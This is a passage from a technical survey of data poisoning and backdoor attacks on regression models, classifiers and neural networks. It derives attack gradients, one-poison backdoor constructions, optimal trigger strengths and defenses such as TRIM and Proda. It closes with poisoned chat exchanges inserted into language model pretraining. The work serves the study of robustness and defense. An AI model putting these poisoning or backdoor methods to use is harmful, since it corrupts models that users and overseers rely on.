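In a separate comparison without poisoning, Huang and colleagues studied how a method's accuracy depends on m, the number of dimensions it projects the features onto. They used 50 samples, 75 features and four covariance structures: equal eigenvalues, a gap after the 16th eigenvalue, exponential decay and polynomial decay. They drew β from a standard normal distribution, set ‖β‖/σ to 16, and averaged over 10 trials, with five random projections per trial for methods that needed them.

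PCR generally did better than unregularized random projections, especially when the eigenvalues decayed. It also beat the oracle version, which uses the true population directions, at almost every m. Huang and colleagues attribute this surprising result partly to PCR keeping larger singular values than restricting the data to the true directions does.

A second reason is that discarded signal can act as noise. PCR's discarded components are exactly uncorrelated with the kept ones in the training sample, so they do not distort the fit. Population directions are usually correlated in a finite sample, even if they are uncorrelated in the population, and the signal along the discarded ones then leaks into the coefficients of the others. For uncorrelated features of equal variance and noise-free labels, the excess risk of a random projection with m < n tends to

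‖β‖²·(1 − m/p)/(1 − m/n),

while PCR has an average excess risk of ‖β‖²(1 − m/p). The oracle method behaves like a random projection here, because no direction has more variance than another. For n = 50 and p = 75, the formulas give:

| Dimensions m | Random projection or oracle | PCR |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08‖β‖² | 0.87‖β‖² |
| 25 | 1.33‖β‖² | 0.67‖β‖² |
| 40 | 2.33‖β‖² | 0.47‖β‖² |
| 49 | 17.3‖β‖² | 0.35‖β‖² |

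The random projection has a higher excess risk at all four values of m than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of ‖β‖². Its risk falls again beyond m = n, but with uncorrelated features it only approaches the risk of OLS from above.

With a ridge penalty added and λ tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation, however, random orthogonal projections reached about the same lowest risk as PCR, and in most cases they kept improving as m increased further.

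The simulations also included partial least squares, which resembles PCR but chooses directions that are related to the labels as well as high in variance. Lowering ‖β‖/σ to 2 made partial least squares deteriorate sharply at large m, both for equal eigenvalues and for the gapped covariance. PCR also became less accurate, but the shape of its risk curves hardly changed.

In a final variation, the directions with the least variance had the largest coefficients. For the gapped covariance, PCR then had its lowest error at m = n, where it is the same as OLS. A user who kept every component of a poisoned data set for this reason would also keep the one the attacker created.

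## Experiments with attacks designed against regularized regression

The error that an attack causes in an estimator is a lower bound on the error that the worst attack could cause. It is not an upper bound, and it tells us little about other estimators. The attack of Huang and colleagues therefore shows that OLS is fragile, but it doesn't show how much the error of ridge or PCR would rise under an attack designed against that estimator.

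They conjecture that an attacker would find it much harder to make the risk arbitrarily large with regularized methods. For ridge regression with a fixed λ and bounded labels, the norm bound derived earlier rules this out. But even a bounded risk can be far too high for the model to be useful.

A weak attack can also make an estimator look safer than it is. In the earlier two-dimensional example, testing ridge only with near-duplicates of the honest sample would miss more than half of the harm a single point can do.

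### Poisoning as a two-level problem

A stronger test lets the attacker optimize against the estimator under study. The attacker picks points, the learner refits on the poisoned data, and the attacker measures the resulting error and adjusts the points. For ridge, the attacker's problem is to

maximize W(β̃) over the added points, where β̃ minimizes ‖Ỹ − X̃β‖² + λ‖β‖².

W is the error on a set of clean data, such as a validation set. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because one optimization contains another. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used the approach in 2012 against support vector machine classifiers.

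The difficulty is that β̃ changes whenever a point moves. The attacker can calculate this change from the condition that every ridge fit satisfies:

(X̃ᵀX̃ + λI)β̃ = X̃ᵀỸ.

The condition must still hold after the point has moved, so one can differentiate both sides. Write H = X̃ᵀX̃ + λI, let G be the gradient of W with respect to the coefficients, and let v = H⁻¹G. For one added point (x₀, y₀), this gives

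∂W/∂y₀ = x₀ᵀv,

∂W/∂x₀ = (y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̃)v − (x₀ᵀv)β̃.

The attacker solves one linear system for v, moves the point slightly along the gradient, pulls it back into the permitted range if necessary, refits the model and repeats.

W is not a concave function of x₀, so the search may stop at a local maximum rather than the global one. The label y₀ is easier to optimize. For fixed features, the coefficients of OLS, ridge and PCR are linear in y₀, so the squared error on clean data is a convex quadratic function of y₀. Its maximum over an interval lies at an endpoint, so an attacker need only try the smallest and largest permitted labels.

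The method suits ridge better than overparameterized OLS. With λ = 0, H has no inverse once p exceeds n + 1. The fit also jumps when an exact copy of a training point moves slightly off the span of the training points, so the gradient there poorly predicts how moving the copy changes the fit.

### Attacks on ridge regression and the lasso

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to OLS, ridge, the lasso and the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. The paper gives detailed error figures only for ridge and the lasso, so it does not show whether ridge withstands poisoning better than OLS.

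They used three data sets, for predicting doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. After they turned each category into a separate 0/1 feature, the data sets had 167, 89 and 275 features. They took 1,400 records from each and used a third, about 467, for training. Every training set thus had more samples than features, with p/n between about 0.2 and 0.6.

The attacker knew the training data and the learning method, and added points that made up between 4% and 20% of the training set (about 117 points at 20%). All features and labels had to lie between 0 and 1, the range of the clean data. Jagielski and colleagues set λ by cross-validation and treated it as a constant when they calculated gradients.

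Each search started from randomly chosen training points with changed labels. One version replaced each label y with 1 − y, and the other also rounded the result to 0 or 1. The experiments also varied whether the attacker optimized the label along with the features, and whether W was the error on a validation set or the penalized error on the clean training data. These choices greatly affected the results. The table gives the lasso's error on house prices with 20% poison.

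| Starting label | Optimized variables | Data used for W | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − y | Features | Training | 0.054 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Training | 0.052 |
| Rounded | Features | Training | 0.172 |
| Rounded | Features and label | Training | 0.172 |
| 1 − y | Features and label | Validation | 0.369 |

The first row shows the attack they adapted from earlier work on classifiers. The attack in the last row did nearly seven times as much harm to the same estimator with the same number of points. An error of 0.369 is also worse than predicting 0.5 for every house, which would never produce an error above 0.25 because all labels lie between 0 and 1.

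Even the best of these attacks may do far less damage than the worst possible attack. For the lasso, Jagielski and colleagues used the OLS formula for the gradient, although lasso coefficients that equal zero usually stay at zero when a point moves slightly. They also tested an attacker who does not know the training data and optimizes the points on a substitute sample. For the lasso on house prices, these points produced an error 78% higher than points optimized on the real training set, so the search on the real data evidently missed some more damaging points.

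A much faster attack sometimes worked as well as the optimized one. It draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, rounds their features to 0 or 1, and gives each point whichever extreme label is further from the model's prediction. The attack took about a tenth of a second on the house data, compared with 337 seconds for the optimized attack on ridge. The two attacks did similar harm to ridge on the health and loan data. On a data set of PDF files, some of which carried malware, the faster attack did 40% more harm to ridge than the optimized one.

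The attacks greatly increased the error of regularized models. On house prices, the optimized attack raised ridge's error to 60 times its clean value, and the largest increase in any experiment was by a factor of 156. With 20% poison in the health data, half of the patients' predicted warfarin doses changed by at least 151% under ridge and at least 139% under the lasso. Even 8% poison changed half of the doses by 75% or more. These results are consistent with the norm bound, which allows a large error when λ is small. They show that a penalty chosen for accuracy on clean data does not keep the harm low when an attacker controls many points.

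### The TRIM defense

Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defense, TRIM, which adapts trimmed least squares to regularized regression. Like the search of Liu and colleagues, it alternates between fitting the model and keeping the n samples with the smallest residuals, where n is the number of unpoisoned samples. The procedure always ends because the error never rises from one round to the next and there are finitely many subsets.

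In the experiments, TRIM took about 0.02 seconds and kept the error within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data. Older robust methods did much worse. For ridge on house prices, Huber regression increased the error to more than three times that of the undefended poisoned model. RANSAC, which fits random subsets and looks for one that agrees with most of the data, left the error at 4.7 times its clean value. Jagielski and colleagues say these methods failed because the poisoned points resemble ordinary data. The Huber result need not contradict the limit derived earlier for Huber regression with a ridge penalty, because that limit grows with the number of false points and is very loose when the penalty is small.

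TRIM's success has the same limitation as ridge's success against an attack on OLS. The attacker optimized the points against models without a defense, so the tests do not show how TRIM would fare against points designed to survive the trimming. TRIM also received the correct number of poisoned samples as an input, which a real user would have to estimate.

Its theoretical guarantee does cover every attacker, but it is weaker than it looks. Let α be the number of added points divided by the number of honest ones. If TRIM finds the best possible subset, then some (1 − α)n of the honest samples have a mean squared error of at most

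L/(1 − α),

where L is the training loss of the clean model, including its penalty. At a poisoning rate of 20%, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on all honest data must then be similar. But the subset in the theorem depends on the fitted model, and it may leave out exactly the samples that the model predicts badly.

Suppose only 20 of 100 honest samples have a nonzero value for some feature. The attacker adds 25 samples that have the same nonzero value for this feature, zeros for all the others, and the same false label. One coefficient can fit these 25 samples perfectly, but the honest samples contain noise, so TRIM can get a lower error by discarding the 20 honest samples and five of the false ones than by discarding all 25 false ones. The guarantee still holds because the other 80 honest samples have small errors, but the model is wrong whenever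 the feature is nonzero. Liu and colleagues' condition for recovering a subspace fails in this example because too few honest samples vary along one direction.

TRIM has another problem in the overparameterized case. When p ≥ n, OLS can fit any n linearly independent samples exactly, so every such subset has zero error and TRIM cannot use error to identify the unpoisoned one. Telling them apart requires a penalty or fewer features.

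### A direct comparison of OLS and ridge

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, report errors for all four estimators. They used versions of the same three data sets and added one on bicycle rentals. They call the attack of Jagielski and colleagues Opt. It targets the loss on clean data, whereas their own new attack, Nopt, maximizes the loss on the whole poisoned training set. Each table cell gives the error at 20% poison, first under Opt and then under Nopt.

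| Data set | OLS | Ridge | Lasso | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.055, 0.07 | 0.07, 0.10 | 0.085, 0.10 | 0.04, 0.08 |
| Loans | 0.061, 0.081 | 0.043, 0.095 | 0.062, 0.094 | 0.032, 0.091 |
| Warfarin | 0.077, 0.10 | 0.134, 0.145 | 0.11, 0.14 | 0.031, 0.11 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.04, 0.16 | 0.036, 0.15 | 0.049, 0.15 | 0.041, 0.157 |

Ridge had higher error than OLS in five of the eight comparisons. The elastic net had the lowest error on three data sets under Opt, but lost that advantage under Nopt.

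However, this is weak evidence about robustness. Wen and colleagues explain the higher numbers for Nopt by its effect on training error, so the table may report error on the poisoned training set instead of error on fresh data. No linear model has a lower training error than OLS on the same training set, so this measure would favor OLS however fragile it was. With p > n the measure would be useless, because OLS fits the poisoned training set exactly even when its risk is very large.

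In another table, Wen and colleagues also repeat the OLS and ridge figures as lasso results for 4% and 12% poison, so at least one of the two tables must be wrong. Nopt also did not clearly improve on the 2018 attack by Jagielski and colleagues. It produced an error of 0.10 for the lasso on house prices, while the earlier attack produced 0.369 with the same share of poison, although the two groups may have prepared the data and measured the error differently.

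Even a sound comparison on these data sets could find little difference between ridge and OLS without contradicting the theory for p > n. Let s be the smallest singular value of the clean data when p ≤ n. As shown earlier, one added point can move the OLS coefficients by at most |e|/(2s), where e is the gap between its label and the clean prediction. Treating the ridge penalty as extra data, as before, raises the smallest singular value to √(s² + λ), so the limit for ridge is

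|e|/(2√(s² + λ)).

When λ = 1, the ridge limit is only half a percent below the OLS limit if s = 10, but about a tenth of it if s = 0.1. When p > n, OLS has no limit, while the ridge limit is |e|/(2√λ). Ridge therefore helps little when λ is small relative to s², and a user with plenty of samples may well choose such a λ.

A dataset with more samples than features can still have the weakness of the overparameterized case. If a rare category appears in no training record, its 0/1 feature is always zero in training, so the training data do not span the feature space. An attacker can copy a record, set the missing feature to a tiny positive value and change the label. OLS then gives that feature a huge coefficient, which ruins predictions for every later record in the rare category. The house data have 275 features and only about 467 training records, so some categories are probably missing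 from training.

### Defense by random subsets

Wen and colleagues also proposed a defense called Proda. It draws many small groups of samples at random, in the hope that at least one group contains no poison, and fits a model to each. For each model it keeps the n samples closest to the prediction and refits, and it finally returns the set with the smallest error. If a share α of the data is poisoned and each group has g samples, a single group is clean with probability (1 − α)^g. The method therefore draws enough groups, B, to satisfy

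(1 − (1 − α)^g)^B ≤ 10⁻⁵.

With α = 0.2 and g = 50, this requires about 807,000 groups. Wen and colleagues recommend Proda over TRIM because they estimate that TRIM could take exponential time in the worst case, but that estimate comes from an upper limit on TRIM's number of rounds. They also estimate that TRIM takes 0.02 seconds on average and Proda with g = 50 takes 807 seconds.

The number of groups also grows exponentially with the number of features, because g must be at least p + 1. With all 275 features of the house data, Proda would need about 6 × 10²⁷ groups. The tests of the defense used only the first three to eight features of each data set. When p ≥ n, no group of p + 1 honest samples exists, so the method cannot work as intended.

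With at most eight features, Proda produced very low errors. On house prices with 20% poison, the error was 0.005, compared with 0.03 for clean data. But this appears to be the error on only the samples that Proda kept, and discarding samples with large residuals automatically lowers the error. Proda also needed a good guess of the poisoning rate. When the user assumed 10% and the true rate was 20%, the error was 0.075.

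### Choosing λ under attack

All these experiments fixed λ before the attack, but a user who sees the model's accuracy fall might choose a larger value. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue that holding λ constant makes regularization look less useful than it is. Their main example is a 2015 study in which Xiao and colleagues attacked linear classifiers with ridge, lasso and elastic-net penalties. All were very vulnerable, but the study used the same λ no matter how much poison was added.

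The 2023 paper extends a smaller study from 2020. It assumes that the learner has a small set of validation data known to be clean, and chooses λ to minimize the error on it. The attacker knows this set too, and tries to maximize the same error. The problem becomes

min over λ, max over the poison, of the validation error of the model fitted to the poisoned data.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues solve the optimization problem approximately by alternately adjusting λ and the poisoned features. To avoid training the model to completion at every step, they run a limited number of training iterations and work backward through them to calculate the gradients. A typical search changes 350 poisoned images at once, or 274,400 pixel values for the smaller images.

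The experiments tested logistic regression, a linear classification method, on three tasks: telling handwritten zeros from eights, trousers from pullovers, and airplanes from frogs. Each task had 5,000 training images and 500 or 1,000 trusted validation images. The images had 784 or 3,072 features, so there were again more samples than features. The attacker replaced up to 1,750 training images, or 35%, with poisoned, falsely labeled ones. All results are averages over 10 random splits of the data.

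The attack raised the test error sharply both without regularization and when λ was chosen by cross-validation on clean data, which confirms that tuning for clean accuracy alone offers little protection. A very large fixed penalty limited the damage but made the classifier less accurate without an attack, especially on airplanes and frogs. When the learner chose λ with the trusted data, the classifier was about as accurate on clean data as the unregularized one, and under heavy poisoning its error was close to that of the model with the very large penalty. The selected λ rose as the share of poison increased and then leveled off. Ridge and lasso penalties gave similar protection.

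A weakness of the comparison is that both searches are imperfect, so the attacker may have come closer to the worst case for a fixed λ than for one that changes during the search. However, the formulation is pessimistic for the learner because it lets the attacker respond to the chosen λ, whereas a real learner can choose λ after the data has been poisoned. An exact solution would therefore never understate the harm to such a learner on the validation data.

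When the learner chose λ with a smaller trusted validation set, test errors were lower on the digits and clothing but higher on the airplanes and frogs. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues explain that a larger set also helps the attacker, whose points then do more damage on data outside that set. The experiments assume that the attacker can see the validation data. If the learner keeps the data secret, the attacker loses this benefit.

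### The same effect in ridge regression

The two-dimensional example lets us check whether the result carries over to ridge regression with more features than honest samples. The honest sample is (1, 0) with label 1, and the attacker adds K identical copies of (1, 0.1) with label 0. The ridge coefficients are

β̃ = (0.01K + λ, −0.1K)/(0.01K(1 + λ) + λ(1 + K + λ)).

Suppose the learner has enough trusted data to find the λ with the lowest excess risk.

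| Poisoned copies K | Best λ | Excess risk with best λ | Excess risk of OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 100 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 100 |

The best λ for clean data is zero, because the label has no noise, and a learner who kept that value would get the OLS result. A learner who uses trusted data to choose λ picks a larger value as the amount of poison grows, as with the classifiers. The excess risk also rises, but it stays below 1, the excess risk of always predicting zero, because a learner who can make λ as large as necessary can always do at least that well.

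Cross-validation on the poisoned data gives a very different answer. With a single poisoned point, the leave-one-out error falls as λ grows, so the learner would choose the largest λ available. With two or more copies, the model predicts each omitted copy perfectly from the remaining samples if λ is zero, and any positive λ makes this prediction worse. The error at the omitted honest sample is 1 for every λ, so the learner would choose λ = 0 and get an excess risk of 100. An attacker can thus make cross-validation select λ = 0 by submitting the same record twice, but not if the validation data are trustworthy.

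### Poisoned database indexes

Recent work on one simple kind of regression presents both an attack and a limit on what any attack could do. Some databases use a learned index, in which a linear regression predicts a record's position in a sorted list from its numeric key. The database then searches around the predicted position, so larger errors slow the search.

An attacker who can insert records can poison this regression. The attacker chooses only the key, because sorting determines its position. But each new key shifts all larger keys by one place, so a single insertion changes many labels. The relevant measure here is the error on the poisoned training data, since the database has to find all the keys it stores.

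Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed an attack on such regressions in 2022. It tries every free position next to an existing key, inserts a key where it raises the error most, and repeats. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026), in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, proved that this attack is optimal when it inserts a single key. As a new key moves through the gap between two existing ones, the error either keeps rising, keeps falling, or falls and then rises, so it is largest at one end of the gap.

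Choosing keys one at a time is not always optimal, contrary to what the 2022 experiments suggested. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the step-by-step attack inserts 12 and then 10, but inserting 37 and 38 does more harm. Sato and colleagues proved that every key in an optimal attack is next to an existing key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other inserted keys. This makes it possible to find the exact optimum for small problems.

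For larger problems, they derived an upper limit on the harm. The regression chooses the slope with the smallest error, so the largest error that insertions can cause at any fixed slope is an upper limit, and the best slope to use is the one that makes this limit lowest. To simplify the calculation, they let the attacker insert duplicates, which can only raise the limit. For a fixed positive slope, the worst attack then puts all the added keys either at one existing key or at the two ends of the list, so there are few cases to check.

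Across 3,000 tests with 1,000 keys each, this limit was on average 3% above the error from the step-by-step attack, and never more than 25% above it. The gap was occasionally wider for other numbers of keys. In problems small enough to compute the true optimum, the limit exceeded it by at most 9%. The experiments on ridge and the lasso described above include no comparable limit, so they don't show how much more error a better attack would cause.

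These regressions show that large samples and few parameters are not enough to make least squares safe. They have only two coefficients and no penalty, so whether ridge would help remains untested here. Adding 4% poisoned keys raised the mean squared error by up to a factor of 10. With 20% poisoned keys, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long, while randomly chosen keys had almost no effect. The slowdown is much smaller than the rise in error because the number of search steps grows only with the logarithm of the distance to the correct position. A database operator can use the upper limit to calculate how many keys untrusted users may insert before the error could exceed a chosen tolerance.

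## Backdoor attacks: high-dimensional theory and tests on neural networks

The norm bounds for ridge and PCR limit the error on clean data, but a backdoor attack can succeed without changing that error. If the attacker adds a trigger of size b along a unit vector v to an input, a linear model's prediction changes by b·vᵀβ̂. The attacker needs only a moderate weight along v, and can make up for a small weight with a larger trigger.

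### Triggers in an unused direction

The simplest case is a direction v along which clean data are always zero, such as a pixel that is black in every image. Suppose the attacker adds K copies of the point tv with label y₀. Ridge then gives v the weight

vᵀβ̂ = Kty₀/(Kt² + λ)

and leaves the rest of β̂ as it was. Predictions for clean inputs don't change, so the excess risk doesn't either. With λ = 0.1 and a single point with t = 1 and y₀ = 1, the weight is 0.91, and a trigger of size 1 raises any prediction by 0.91.

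Ridge still makes the attack harder. The earlier bound for K added points limits the weight to √K·|y₀|/(2√λ), so changing a prediction by Δ requires a trigger of size at least 2√λ·|Δ|/(√K·|y₀|). Under OLS the weight is y₀/t, so the attacker can use a smaller trigger by choosing a smaller t.

PCR leaves out v until √K·t exceeds s_k. As before, v then replaces the weakest honest direction, which may reveal the attack by raising the clean error.

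### One poisoned sample can be enough

When clean data vary in every direction, the honest samples can counteract the poisoned one. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single sample can still plant a backdoor in a regularized linear model. The attacker sees none of the training data and needs to know only the number n of honest samples, a limit R on their length, a limit B on the size of the model's predictions, and the learning algorithm with its penalty.

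In the classification version, labels are +1 or −1, and the learner minimizes the hinge loss plus a ridge penalty:

(λ/2)‖β‖² + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢxᵢᵀβ).

The attacker draws a random direction u and adds the point ru with label +1. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given sample, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between u and every honest sample is at most some small number τ in absolute value.

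Now suppose that the trained model gives the poisoned point a score below 1. The point then pulls the weight along u upward with strength r, while the honest samples together pull it down with strength at most nτR. Setting the gradient to zero gives uᵀβ̂ ≥ (r − nτR)/λ, so the score is at least r(r − nτR)/λ. This contradicts a score below 1 as soon as

r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4λ)).

At test time, the attacker adds a trigger, B times the poisoned point, to an input. Clean scores are never below −B and the trigger raises the score by at least B, so the model puts every triggered input in class +1.

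A larger penalty raises the required length, but only slightly when nτR is already large. With 10,000 samples, 3,072 features and a 1% risk of failure, τ is about 0.09. The poisoned point must then be about 880 times as long as R, and the test-time trigger is B times as long as the point. The weight along u can be very small because the long trigger makes up for it. A cap on the length of inputs, like the one Huang and colleagues assume for added points, rules out the construction. Peinemann and colleagues found that much shorter points reached 100% success on real data sets, but they do not study whether a defender could detect the points.

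The regression version gives the poisoned point the label B and guarantees a prediction within a chosen error e of that label. It needs an even longer point, because squared loss pulls less as the prediction approaches the label. For small λ, the required length is about 2BnτR/e. The attacker also queries the trained model to find the trigger size that produces exactly the desired prediction, although experiments without queries gave similar errors. In an unused direction, the formula above shows that a length of √(λ(B − e)/e) is enough. (The published threshold is √2 times as long, because the gradient in the paper omits a factor of 2.)

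Peinemann and colleagues prove that, for an unused direction, the poisoned model makes the same predictions on clean data as the clean model. For other directions, they prove that the poisoned model's clean risk is at most n/(n − 1) times its risk on a mixture of clean data and the poisoned point. Both risks are those of the poisoned model and can be large, so the bound does not show that the harm is limited, though they take it as evidence of this.

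### The best strength for a training trigger

Many backdoor attacks poison a few percent of the data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this case for two classes of Gaussian samples with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance C. The attacker takes samples from class −1 that make up a share φ of the training set, adds the trigger av to each and relabels them +1. At test time, the attacker uses the trigger bv. Practical limits, such as the size of a sticker on a road sign, may restrict b, but the attacker can choose any value of a.

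The learner fits a linear classifier with a ridge penalty, and n and p grow together at a fixed ratio. With squared loss, this is ridge regression on the labels ±1, and Flynn and colleagues derive exact limits for a trigger direction unrelated to μ. They prove that the weight on the trigger first rises with a and then falls toward zero, because a small weight is enough to fit the poisoned samples once a is large. The alignment μᵀβ̂ with the clean signal increases with a. The most effective trigger direction is the one in which clean data vary least.

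For other convex losses, including the logistic loss, they prove that the peak exists. They also prove that with far more samples than features, the model approaches one trained without the poisoned samples as *a* grows.

### More regularization can help the attacker

Flynn and colleagues hold λ fixed, but their formulas let us vary it. Take uncorrelated features of unit variance, and write γ = p/n and M = ‖μ‖². Let g be the solution of

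λ/n = (1/g − γ)(1 − g)

that is below both 1 and 1/γ. Without a penalty, g is the smaller of those two numbers, and it falls toward zero as λ grows. The trigger weight w = vᵀβ̂ and the clean alignment c = μᵀβ̂ tend to

w = φag(1 + 2g(1 − φ)M)/D,

c = gM(1 − 2φ + gφ(1 − φ)a²)/D,

where D = 1 + gM + gφa²(1 + g(1 − φ)M). The score of a triggered sample from class −1 is then approximately normal with mean bw − c and variance

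σ² = (c²/M + w² + γg²E)/(1 − γg²), where E = (1 − φ)(1 − c)² + φ(1 + c − aw)².

The attack succeeds if the score is positive, which happens with probability Φ((bw − c)/σ), where Φ is the normal distribution function. Clean accuracy is Φ(c/σ). The table uses p/n = 1.1, ‖μ‖ = 2, 5% poison and a test trigger of size b = 6.

| λ/n | Clean accuracy, a = 6 | Attack success, a = 6 | Value of a with the largest trigger weight | Attack success at that a |
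|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 58% | 4.8 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 64% | 5.5 | 65% |
| 1 | 93% | 57% | 7.4 | 58% |
| 10 | 95% | 31% | 15.6 | 52% |
| 100 | 96% | 21% | 45 | 93% |

With a fixed at 6, a small ridge penalty raises the attack success rate from 58% to 64%. Because p/n is close to 1, OLS is too noisy to reproduce either the honest signal or the backdoor reliably, and ridge makes both more reliable. Larger penalties weaken the attack, but the success rate never drops below about 20%, compared with about 4% for a heavily regularized model trained on clean data. Shrinking all coefficients by the same factor does not change the sign of any score, however small the coefficients become.

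An attacker who knows λ can succeed much more often by using a longer training trigger. Ridge shrinks a direction less if the training data vary strongly along it, and a long trigger creates that variation. At λ/n = 100, an attack with a training trigger of length 45 succeeds 93% of the time, and clean accuracy is still about 94%. With 10,000 features, such a trigger is less than half as long as an ordinary sample.

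The formulas also show an exception to Flynn and colleagues' conclusion that clean accuracy increases with a. They prove that the alignment c increases, but accuracy also depends on the spread σ, to which the trigger weight contributes. In the setting of the table with λ/n = 10, clean accuracy falls slightly as a goes from 0 to 6, from 95.5% to 95.2%, although c increases. Flynn and colleagues neglect the trigger's contribution to the spread. This is reasonable in their main example, a logistic regression on two classes of CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), where the trigger accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance of the scores.

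### From linear models to networks

Peinemann and colleagues extend their proof to networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The proof covers any number of layers, but the layers must be very wide and have no bias terms, and the weights must stay close to their random starting values. Under these conditions, the network eventually gives a positive output for a single poisoned sample x_p during training, provided x_p is long enough.

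The trigger works because multiplying the input of such a network by α > 0 multiplies its output f by α. Hence

f(x + αx_p) = α·f(x_p + x/α),

and for large α the right-hand side is close to α·f(x_p), which is positive. This step assumes that the network still gives x_p a positive output at the end of training, and that the attacker knows how quickly the output can change near x_p. The training objective in the theorem has no penalty, so the link from linear models to networks is proved only for unregularized training.

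Experiments on neural networks support the results on trigger strength, but the results have not been proved for networks. Flynn and colleagues trained the 18-layer image network ResNet-18 to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% poison and a 2 × 2-pixel trigger in the corner. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger, while attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate test, the attack worked best when the trigger pointed in a direction along which the images vary little.

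Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, approaches networks through kernel ridge regression, which replaces the products xᵀx′ in ridge regression by another measure of similarity, k(x, x′). Suppose the attacker adds m nearly identical samples at a point ζ with label y₀. If these samples dominate the prediction at a triggered input x₀, they change it by

m·k(x₀, ζ)·y₀/(λ + m·k(ζ, ζ)).

The formula for an unused direction is the special case k(x, x′) = xᵀx′. The number of copies an attacker needs grows in proportion to λ, but with enough copies the change approaches y₀·k(x₀, ζ)/k(ζ, ζ) for every λ.

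Kernel models can also hide a backdoor in a way that linear models cannot. A defender can look for backdoors by checking whether the loss is unusually sensitive to some direction of the input. In a linear model, the gradient of the prediction is β̂ at every input, so a heavy weight on the trigger is visible everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel, the poisoned samples instead create a smooth peak in the prediction, where the slope is close to zero. Granziol concludes that a triggered input near the peak can have the full effect without a visible signal. However, the proof covers only the part of the loss's curvature that comes from the slope. The other part is proportional to the prediction error and may not vanish if the defender computes the loss with the correct label.

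Granziol calls kernel ridge an exact model of wide networks, but applying it to the networks in the experiments is an assumption. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the trigger moved images from other classes toward the target class in the network's last-layer features. This fits the idea that triggered inputs become near-copies of one another. But the network learned those features during training, whereas in the kernel theory they are given in advance.

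The paper also tests a defense that penalizes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In kernel ridge regression, this penalty reduces the effect of the poison, but Granziol proves that it also increases the training error. For linear regression, it amounts to a larger ridge penalty, so it cannot target the trigger specifically.

Granziol measured the same trade-off in 110-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Stronger gradient penalties lowered attack success but always lowered test accuracy too. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images was not an effective defense by itself, but combined with the penalty it forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data. Training for 450 passes through the data instead of 90 increased training accuracy but also made the backdoor more effective.

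### Clean performance as the poison rate grows

Backdoor data can also make a model worse on ordinary inputs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves that for smooth problems with a well-defined optimum, the excess risk is normally proportional to ε² when the share ε of poisoned data is small. The learned parameters move in proportion to ε, and the clean risk is flat at its minimum, so the first-order effect is zero.

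A regression with one feature of unit variance shows this. Let the honest labels be βx and the poisoned ones −βx. With plenty of data, OLS estimates (1 − 2ε)β, and its excess risk is 4ε²β². Ridge with ℓ = λ/n behaves differently, because its clean fit is biased and therefore not at the minimum of the clean risk. Poisoning increases its excess risk by

β²(4ℓε + 4ε²)/(1 + ℓ)².

At ε = 0.01 and ℓ = 0.1, the increase is 0.0036β² for ridge and 0.0004β² for OLS. So a ridge penalty can make a model more sensitive to a small share of false labels when there are many more samples than features.

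Halder and colleagues then construct a regression in which the harm grows as a fractional power of ε. Each sample has one nonzero feature, whose squared size is proportional to a random number U with P(U > z) = z^(−q). Very large values are therefore fairly common, especially if q is small. The learner caps each sample's contribution at a level T. A high cap preserves the information in large clean samples but gives poisoned samples more influence, because the attacker's label errors grow with T. The model allows a ridge penalty, but the main result sets it to zero, so the cap limits the influence of poisoned samples.

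The exponent depends on the ratio of features to samples. If p/n stays fixed as ε goes to zero, each feature has only a few samples, and one poisoned sample can dominate it. A share of features proportional to ε then has a squared error of order T². Adding the cost of capping honest data gives an excess risk of

K₁T^(−q) + K₂εT²,

where K₁ and K₂ don't depend on ε or T. The best cap is proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the excess risk proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

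If p/n goes to zero first, every feature has many honest samples to dilute the poison. The excess risk is then of the form

(K₃T^(−(q−1)) + K₄εT)²,

and with the best cap it is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison rate to a quarter only halves the harm in the first case but quarters it in the second. Simulations for q between 1.5 and 4 matched both exponents. When q is above about 1.24, a small amount of poison does more harm with p/n fixed than with abundant data.

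Halder and colleagues designed this theory to explain measurements on language models. They trained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text and inserted poisoned chat exchanges. Each exchange contained a rare character repeated ten times, followed by either random text or a French translation of an English document. They measured only perplexity on clean text, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, and did not test whether the trigger worked. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to a power of ε. The exponent was not a whole number, changed during training, and was higher for larger models at the end of their planned training. The results for different sizes are not fully comparable, because the largest model's listed training budget, 39.9 billion tokens, is about twice what the paper's formula gives.

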